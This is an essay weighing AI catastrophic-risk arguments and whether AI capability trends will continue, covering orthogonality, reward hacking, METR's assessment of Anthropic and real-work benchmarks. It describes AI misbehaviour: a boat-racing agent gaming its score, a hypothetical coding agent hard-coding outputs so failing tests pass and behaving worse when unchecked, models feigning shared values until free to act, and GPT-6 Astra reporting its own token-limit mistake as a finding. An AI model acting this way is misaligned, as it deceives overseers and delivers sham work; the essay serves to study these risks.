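In reinforcement learning, developers choose a score for the system to maximize instead of writing out what they want. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it steered the boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

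The boat-racing example is the best starting point for the argument that ability will outrun understanding. A system trained only on points can score well without the concept of a race, so training doesn't push it to form one. Answers in mathematics and programming are also easy to score, while it is much harder to score something like whether a piece of advice still looked good a year later. If developers spend most of a hundredfold increase in compute on tasks that are easy to score, skill at those tasks should grow faster than the grasp of everything else.

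This argument is much weaker for language models, because they first learn from text that people wrote. To predict the next sentence of an angry customer's letter, a model needs some idea of what the customer wanted and didn't get. Later training on scores may still teach it to ignore that knowledge. But the model would then understand what people want without adopting it as a goal, and it could have told its developers what was wrong with the score.

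### Whether intelligence includes understanding

Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calls stories about literal-minded AI "self-refuting" because they need a system that is clever enough to rewire human brains but wrecks the world through an elementary misunderstanding. In his view, working out what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence itself, so they can't be features that engineers forget to install.

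In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She responds to her colleague Stuart Russell's example of a machine that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to eliminate the human population. Human intelligence, she replies, is tightly integrated, and its reasoning is hard to separate from its emotions, desires and social sense. She argues that a generally intelligent machine's goals would develop together with its other qualities as it lived in human society, and that its common sense and values would restrain it, though she says she can't prove this.

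Pinker's argument is very strong against the worry that a powerful system would misunderstand what people want. A system that could outmaneuver people would have to predict them, and it could hardly do that without knowing what they want. Guessing an intention in a narrow setting may not even take general intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) describes DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a command on an old Lisp computer that tried to work out what the user had meant by a faulty command and succeeded surprisingly often.

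But a few paragraphs earlier, Pinker also argues that being smart is different from wanting something, to counter the fear that a clever machine would crave power. If intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it doesn't bring a desire to do what the speaker meant either, and he gives no separate argument that it would. Mitchell avoids this problem by denying that intelligence and goals can be separated. Her evidence comes from humans, but even among humans, a good con artist has excellent social judgment and uses it against his victims.

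Pinker also argues that people wouldn't hand control to a machine without testing it, and that safety engineering in rich societies has cut deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95% from their early twentieth-century peaks. People made those gains by learning from many accidents, each small enough to survive. That record is reassuring about failures that show up early and often, such as a boat going in circles, but less so about one that appears only when M reaches 100,000.

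### Knowing without caring

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard statement of the view that intelligence and motive are separate. Its orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

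The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. If so, learning everything about human wishes would not by itself make a system want to fulfill them. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom argues, some other desire could be strong enough to override whatever motivation the beliefs bring. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. We might call him irrational, but he could plan brilliantly around this preference.

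Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, he says in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. The thesis implies that a system a hundred times more capable need not share human goals, but it gives no probability that training would produce one that doesn't.

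Bales and colleagues discuss two objections. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for planning skill, but argue that a system dangerous to humanity would also need the ability to reflect on its goals, and would then revise the bad ones. But plenty of intelligent people have threatened whole populations without revising their goals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has the better objection, which is that what matters is which goals real systems will develop, and that human intentions, training data and technical limits all constrain those goals. Anyone arguing from orthogonality to danger therefore also has to make a claim about which goals training will produce.

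In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote about a genie that knows what its owner wants but doesn't care. He argued that a superintelligence would understand human wishes better than people do, but its developers have to set its goals while it is still weak, and they will make mistakes. By the time it is clever enough to see the mistakes, it is already pursuing the mistaken goals. Telling it to adopt the right goals works only if it already wants to follow that instruction in the sense its developers intended.

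MIRI's researchers compared this to human evolution. People know that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, but understanding the process that made them didn't change what they wanted, and they still use contraception.

Language models don't follow the order of events Bensinger describes, because they learn from human text before developers do most of the work on their behavior. A developer can therefore describe a wish in plain English to a model that has already learned roughly what the words mean. Nobody has to define kindness in code, but developers still have to get the model to act on the description.

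### Barnett's challenge and the replies

Once GPT-4 was in wide use, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's researchers should revise their views on what they called the value identification problem. Solving it would mean having an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. A system that merely understands human values wouldn't be enough, because it might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett says he isn't accusing the researchers of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values.

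Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function. It answers ethical questions sensibly and openly, so developers could ask a later version whether an outcome is good. It also generally does what he means rather than what he literally wrote.

Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, as evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse has an enchanted broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called the scene a fairly realistic picture of AI. He also treated learning the right objective and getting a system to pursue it as separate critical tasks. Barnett also quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

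All three researchers replied. Yudkowsky said he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments easily, and that the hard part was getting something so complicated into its preferences. He compared the help from better prediction to the help smoother ball bearings would give someone building a perpetual-motion machine. Soares pointed to the abstract of his own paper, which already said that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. Bensinger said the sentence Barnett had quoted was about finding the preferences inside an AI's model of a person and connecting them to the AI's goals in a way that survives large changes in the model.

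The replies are convincing on what MIRI had claimed about understanding, though Barnett had conceded that point at the start. They are weaker on specification. MIRI's writing did present putting human wishes into a form a computer could use as a serious difficulty, and that now looks easier. Barnett quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early.

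Bensinger also asked what developers gain by consulting an AI about human values when they could always have consulted a person. One reader of the exchange made the good point that a person on the phone lacks the context and is far too slow to ask about every decision, while a language model inside the system can share its context and keep up with it.

Soares's remaining objection is harder to meet. He doubts that answering ethical questions sensibly is enough to find an objective that stays good when a very powerful optimizer pursues it, and he thinks ordinary people can't find one directly either. GPT-4 could easily have told you that the explosion in the Outcome Pump example is a bad rescue. But to supply such an objective, it would have to correctly judge every strange plan that a much stronger system could come up with, including plans that only look good.

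Another reader explained why a more able model might be no more likely to adopt human values, even though it can describe them more easily. Suppose training tends to produce whichever successful goal takes the fewest bits to specify, given what the model already knows, and each extra bit halves the odds. If "do what people want" takes 50 bits and some unwanted goal that earns the same score takes 40, the unwanted goal is favored by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. A model that knows more about the world might need only 30 bits for the first goal and 20 for the second. Both goals are then easier to specify, but the odds are the same, because they depend only on the difference between the two lengths. Real training may not work like this, and nobody knows the true lengths.

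Barnett replies differently, arguing that models already behave well. He grants that GPT-4 could understand morality without caring about it, or even be lying about its motives, but finds it simpler to suppose that training generalizes well, as it does for many other properties of these models. It would be odd to dismiss this, since we normally judge what people care about by their behavior. However, a model may behave well without either caring or faking, because it has learned to produce whatever its raters approve of, which matches what people want in almost every case that raters can judge.

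### Goals that agree during training

If two goals lead to the same action in every training situation, they earn the same score, so more training of the same kind can't separate them. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding attacks by monsters. It picked up shields for protection, and it kept collecting them after the researchers moved it to places without monsters. This is called goal misgeneralization, and it differs from the boat race because the reward was correct.

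As a system becomes more capable, it may face new situations even if no one moves it to a new setting. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky told a fable about an AI built to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so it seems well behaved. After an upgrade, it thinks of giving people heroin. Its goal hasn't changed, but it now has more options, including some that its training never covered.

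Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that small errors of this kind are so harmful. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single part, such as boredom, could produce a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave it out. People leave out boredom when they write down human values from memory, much as children leave out the nose when they draw a face from memory.

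Grace adds that people's values differ, so a system's values could be some distance from any one person's and still be no worse than another human's. But she says that if training produced a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share the intended values until it was free to act, its real goals could be almost anything.

Her argument is the best reason to think learned values might be good enough. Its weak point is that an image generator produces typical faces, while a planner looks for the plan with the highest score. A fairer comparison would be to search all possible images for the one a face detector rates highest, which needn't look much like a face. The difference matters more the harder future systems search, and a hundredfold increase in ability could well mean searching harder.

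### "Make the failing tests pass"

Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent that a program should take 20% off every price and that two tests are failing. One test expects 80 for a price of 100, and the other expects 40 for a price of 50. The agent adds two lines that return those answers for those two prices. Both tests now pass, but a customer who buys an item priced at 70 still pays 70 instead of 56.

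The same two lines could come from any of the failures, so the programmer has to find out more.

| What the programmer tries | If the agent misunderstood | If it understood but didn't adopt the goal | If it does well only in familiar settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a fresh copy whether the two lines are what she wanted | Answers yes | Answers no | Answers no for familiar programs, and perhaps yes for strange ones |
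| Explains that every price must be right | Fixes the discount | May look for another shortcut | Fixes it, at least in familiar programs |
| Lets the agent see that nobody will check other prices | No change | More shortcuts | No change |
| Compares familiar and unfamiliar kinds of program | Shortcuts in both | Shortcuts in both | Shortcuts mostly in the unfamiliar ones |

No single row settles the matter. A fresh copy that answers "no" shows that the model has the knowledge, but the agent may not have used it in the middle of a long job. A reminder should fix that lapse, but an agent that behaves after a reminder may only have concluded that the programmer is now likely to check. Comparing checked and unchecked work is therefore the most informative test, provided the agent believes that nobody is checking the latter.

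An agent could also do all of this because it lacks skill. It might have written the two lines because it couldn't find the bug, so the programmer should also test it on bugs she knows it can fix. If it repairs the easy bugs but fakes fixes for the hard ones without telling her, it could evidently distinguish a real fix from a fake one and put passing the tests ahead of what she wanted.

### What language models have changed

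Models can now explain what people want, which all but refutes the idea that a very capable system would be too literal-minded to grasp an ordinary request. Pinker and Mitchell were right to reject that idea. These models also weaken the older expectation that AI would learn to understand language only when it was about to become dangerous, too late for developers to use that understanding. A model can now tell the programmer that two special-case lines won't satisfy her, and developers can use such judgments to train other models.

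A narrower doubt is that people may have no settled goals for a model to understand when a sixteen-month project has effects that nobody has had to judge before. A model could predict perfectly which plan people would approve and still choose a bad one, because people sometimes approve of plans for bad reasons.

A system's explanation of what people want shows only what it knows, so it doesn't refute the claim that a system can know what people want and not act on it. Good behavior is better evidence that a system has adopted human goals. There is plenty of it, but most comes from tasks that people can check and from systems much weaker than the ones in question. Most versions of the worry are therefore more accurately described as ability outrunning the adoption of human goals, rather than the understanding of them.

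A model's explanations of what people want are least useful for predicting how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. When someone asks a model why nobody wants to be rescued by an explosion, both the question and the answer resemble text it was trained on. A system a hundred times more powerful would presumably find more plans that no person has thought of, and such plans don't resemble that text.

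## Whether the causes of past progress will hold for another hundredfold

A chart of ability against release date doesn't show why the models improved. Developers used more training compute, better methods and better data, added reinforcement learning after pretraining, and let models use more compute on each answer. The line stays straight only while the combined effect of these changes keeps growing at the same rate.

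The averages given earlier show how much can depend on one cause. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability about 6-fold a year. Ability rises with the logarithm of the product, so in a year it gains

k (ln 5 + ln 6) = k (1.61 + 1.79)

Growth in compute accounts for 47% of the rise in ability. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving, ability would rise about half as fast, and a hundredfold increase in the time horizon would take 46 months instead of 24. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the same increase would take 30 months.

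### How fast each cause is growing

The 6-fold figure for methods combines several sources of progress that may not last equally long. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates two of them. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. These are yearly gains of 1.5-fold and 1.2-fold, or 1.9-fold together, which is far below 6-fold.

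Part of the gap comes from what they left out, such as the companies' private methods and everything after pretraining. Their models were also tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, and many methods help more as models grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If real methods behave like this, some of the progress credited to them would disappear without growth in compute, and the 46 months above is too optimistic.

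| Cause | Growth estimate | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold a year | largest language-model runs since 2020 |
| Better data | 1.5-fold a year | compute saved in small models, 2019–2025 |
| Better recipes | 1.2-fold a year | compute saved in small models, 2019–2025 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10-fold every four months | compute used, as of 2025 |
| Compute spent while answering | 4.6-fold a year | total capacity for running AI agents, 2026 |

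The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and is only a rough stand-in. It measures how much agent work the available chips can handle, which depends on the number of users as well as on how long each model runs on a task.

Researchers can use pretraining loss to see what the later stages contribute, because reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the comparisons, with ability measured on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

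| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o, so their gain of up to 22 points must have come almost entirely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5 had a much better base model but gained only 10 points. Anyone forecasting from loss alone would have ranked these models wrongly.

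### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5's training compute (2025) attributes the choice to the returns to post-training, which is all the training after pretraining.

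Until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason that let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needed only $20 million of pretraining, with the same amount of post-training.

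OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments, training tasks and time, when Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, based on estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI, that a training run of 10²⁷ operations, about 48 times as many as GPT-4 used, would have tied up around half of OpenAI's processors for three months.

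Someone who extended the compute trend in early 2025 would therefore have been wrong about GPT-5's compute but roughly right about its ability, because post-training had replaced pretraining as the main source of improvement. This took little extra compute only because post-training started at about 1% of the budget. If post-training compute grows 10-fold every four months, it matches pretraining compute in eight months, and tripling it again then takes nearly as much compute as tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI expected this growth to last little more than a year, after which developers would have to return to larger training runs.

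### How far the largest runs are above GPT-4

Developers of leading models rarely publish how much compute they used to train them. Epoch AI estimates it from hardware and training time where it can, and otherwise from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates based on scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis |
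|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | hardware and training time |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | low-precision estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | speculative estimate |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | hardware, training time and company statements |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 5 | company statement |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 14 | outside guess |
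| Anthropic's next large run (2027) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 71 | outside guess |

The last three rows come from *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which discusses a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and he later confirmed that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, who made both guesses, pointed out that the biggest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

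None of these figures reaches a hundred times GPT-4's training compute. If compute had grown 5-fold a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest runs would have reached that level in early 2026. So nobody outside the companies has clearly seen what a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 does, let alone one over the models of late 2026.

The estimates suggest that scale, with methods held fixed, explains roughly a sixth to a third of the growth in time horizon since GPT-4. The horizon has grown from 4 minutes to 27 hours, about 400-fold, or 8.7 doublings. By the formula of Ho and colleagues, 5 times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.7 and 22 times multiplies it by 6.8, which is 1.4 to 2.8 doublings. The true share could be higher, because METR changed its tasks along the way and some of the methods may have worked only because the models were larger. But the estimate would have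 to be very wrong for scale to be the main cause.

For 2026 alone, the answer differs by company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from stages after pretraining, and that pretraining then began to improve again. OpenAI measured these losses on a small sample of its own code, and at least one critic suspects that the acceleration is an artifact.

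If the bend is real, it has a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the first drop as combining two years of research. Unused chips would then have allowed several larger runs in quick succession. That makes scale part of the cause, but outsiders can't tell how much it contributed because the published curve plots loss against date, not compute.

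Scale probably explains less of Anthropic's gains, given McCandlish's figure. The likely exception is its largest model family, Mythos and Fable. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that Anthropic's scores fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

### What could slow the next hundredfold

Chip supply is the clearest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a rate that takes five years to reach a hundredfold. If the largest training runs kept growing 5-fold a year, they would reach a hundredfold in 2.9 years, but their share of the chip supply would have to double every year. By then a single run would take about seven times today's share, and developers also need those chips to serve users and run experiments.

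Power and data have also been growing more slowly than training compute. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index showing that training datasets double in size every eight months and the power needed for training doubles every year. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in compute comes with about 18 times the data and 7 times the power. Human-written text can't keep supplying that much data, so more would have to come from models or from tasks with checkable answers.

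Funding for AI has kept growing for longer than many people expected. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. Rising revenue helps pay for it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But a hundred times Anthropic's present spending would be nearly $4 trillion a year. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost of a hundredfold increase in compute, though probably not by enough to make revenue irrelevant.

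Developers could also choose to slow down. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed shared standards based on loss, under which a company would not pass an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. According to oaoage, Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would push effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. GPT-5 is a reason to take this objection seriously, since OpenAI got a better model without a better base model.

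### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI doing AI research is the main thing that could speed up the next hundredfold. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen people at Anthropic and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

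METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it said a ratio of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. On AECI alone, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

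Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure.

Doubling the pace of overall progress would take a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who didn't work on the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers improve methods, while training compute grows separately. To double the total, methods would have to improve 2.9 times as fast on the averages used earlier, or 2 to 3 times as fast by Cotra's estimate. Improving methods takes experiments, which need compute as well as labor.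 If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of Cotra's figure, or 4- to 9-fold. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's final estimate is about 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12-fold, but Kwa (2026), also at METR, gives a lower estimate. Kwa worked from Anthropic's figure that contributors merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and concluded only that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output.

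Others doubt that AI explains so much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute is the compute a company uses for experiments rather than final training runs. Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labor if research compute stays fixed, but only twice the labor if research compute also doubles. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy them more compute, and counting the added compute brings AI's share below half.

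nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, has a simpler alternative. OpenAI's ability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited the first change to AI researchers, so the second may be the same improvement in reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

These explanations of the doubled pace lead to different forecasts. A late improvement in reinforcement learning or a one-time move to a larger model gives no reason to expect another acceleration. If AI is doing much of the research, better models should speed it up again, at least until experiments become the bottleneck. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) argues that a doubling without a visible bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views about compute, but not a bottleneck that appears somewhat later. The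 public evidence for some contribution from AI is much stronger than the evidence for a contribution of 80%.

### Erdil's alternative to extending trends

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought in March 2025 that forecasters were starting from the wrong place. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that trends are often the better guide for tasks that AI systems can already do a little. For tasks they can't do at all, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a system with certain resources can do them:

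- about 10¹⁵ operations per second to run
- about 10²⁴ operations to train, from a billion seconds of life up to the age of 30
- as much data as a person takes in
- a learning algorithm that fits in well under 100 megabytes, because the genome does, and that evolution found with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations

Developers already had the first three for most tasks. GPT-4's training compute was about 20 times the second figure. They lacked an algorithm as good as the brain's, and nobody knows how much searching it takes to find one. Erdil spread the probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between the compute developers had used so far (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵. A thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, or about 20%. Halving this to allow for errors in the model gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which Erdil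 considered too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The arithmetic has the same form as Gott's rule for trends and the same weakness, which is that it turns ignorance about an end point into a probability. The end point here is a physical limit on all the useful computation in evolution, most of which had nothing to do with brains. If the search needs at most 10³⁵ operations, the range runs from 10³⁰ to 10³⁵, and the same three orders of magnitude give a probability of 60% instead of 20%. So for dates, the method requires guessing the width of a range instead of the shape of a curve, and the range is harder to test.

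Erdil's method does better at predicting which tasks AI will learn first. Erdil expects early success where AI has plenty of data or easily obtained reward signals, and where evolution didn't give people an especially efficient algorithm. AI should therefore do well at scientific reasoning before it does well at seeing and moving. AI's mathematical results in 2026 and the slow progress of self-driving both fit this prediction. But performance in competition mathematics was already improving steeply by then, so the successes don't clearly favor Erdil's method over extrapolation. The method is more useful for tasks that have no trend yet, such as much of robotics, because forecasters can at least check whether the data and reward signals exist.

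### Signs of a structural break

OpenAI's loss should provide an early test. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate since February 2026, or almost three years at the earlier rate. If gw is right about the backlog of research, the fall should slow well before 0.70 unless compute grows quickly. A steady fall through 2027 would be hard to explain as catching up on that backlog.

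Anthropic's next large training run could test whether added compute still improves models as much as it has in the past. If Nesov's guesses are right, the run will use 5 times the compute of Fable 5. The formula of Ho and colleagues predicts that, with the same methods, the time horizon would be 2 to 3.3 times as long. A much larger or smaller gain would be evidence that the relationship had changed, but only if Anthropic also published how much its methods had improved, or trained one model at the new size with the old methods.

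Outsiders would need data on both progress and its inputs over the same period to detect a feedback loop. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its compute. If progress sped up again over several quarters while research compute and headcount grew no faster than before, Tadepalli's explanation would fail. If progress slowed once the growth of research compute stopped accelerating, his explanation would look more plausible than METR's.

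A single disappointing model wouldn't be enough to show that the trend had slowed. In February 2025 many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that scaling had ended, but a year later OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling seven times as fast.

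## Whether test results carry over to real work

Even if the causes of past progress hold and the time horizon grows another hundredfold on schedule, it will still describe only the sort of task METR tests, which is mostly software work with a clear success or failure at the end. Ordinary jobs include a lot of other work, such as deciding what is worth doing and noticing that a result looks wrong. An accurate extrapolation of the test results could therefore be a badly wrong prediction of how well AI systems will do those jobs.

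The way developers train models is one reason to expect such a gap. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answer, so it has improved models most in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. Another measure, on which models had no external tools, showed no acceleration, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

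Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who share METR's chart are usually suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the chart covers software engineering.

### Tasks that need judgment

When Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizon chart in November 2026, they also gave models work that a program can't grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

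Models are getting better at this work too. A year earlier, METR had rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", while designs by newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". The bar may be fairly low, since a design can reach it without anyone finding it useful. Two verbal grades also aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, so judgment might be improving as fast as the time horizon or much more slowly. Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

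*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures judgment using agreement among people as the standard. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps the 92 pairs of proposals for which the preference was clear and confident. Human researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

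With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 10 points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance. That same summer, a mathematician had used it to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Anyone who judged its research taste by its mathematics would have greatly overestimated it.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

A more direct approach is to test models on an organization's real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on five kinds of task that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the output on the points they would check in an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

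Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% each, but by Epoch AI's standards someone would still have had to reject or revise their work on every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Again, none met the standard for employees, not even the two in the title, which had the highest ECI scores.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involved judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A competent colleague would probably have caught this mistake, which a test of whether the code ran would have missed.

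Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that automation is two thirds complete. But a standard that accepts only perfect work can hide progress, as with the ten-step tasks discussed earlier, so a moderate improvement in quality could turn a job that almost always needs redoing into one that usually doesn't.

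Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step and has removed it from the test. Removing it was reasonable, but if a test's designers remove each task once models master it, the results will keep showing that models can't do the job.

### Success on one try and success every time

Benchmarks usually report how often a model succeeds on a single attempt, but an employer also wants to know whether it will succeed each time it repeats a task. Suppose a model always gets 80 of an exam's 100 questions right and gets each of the other 20 right four times in five. On one try it scores about 96%. If it must answer a question correctly ten times in a row to get credit, its score falls to about 82%.

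A second model that always fails on the same four questions scores 96% either way. Someone who tried each question once couldn't tell the two models apart and would miss most of the first model's weaknesses.

Small error rates matter more as jobs get longer. A system that makes a fatal mistake on 3% of its steps has an even chance of completing about 23 steps. To have the same chance on a job with a hundred times as many steps, it would need an error rate of about 0.03%, unless it could catch and correct its mistakes. A coding agent can often do that by running tests. GPT-6 Astra had no such test for its token limit, and it based a conclusion on its mistake about that limit.

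### What agents finish at OpenAI

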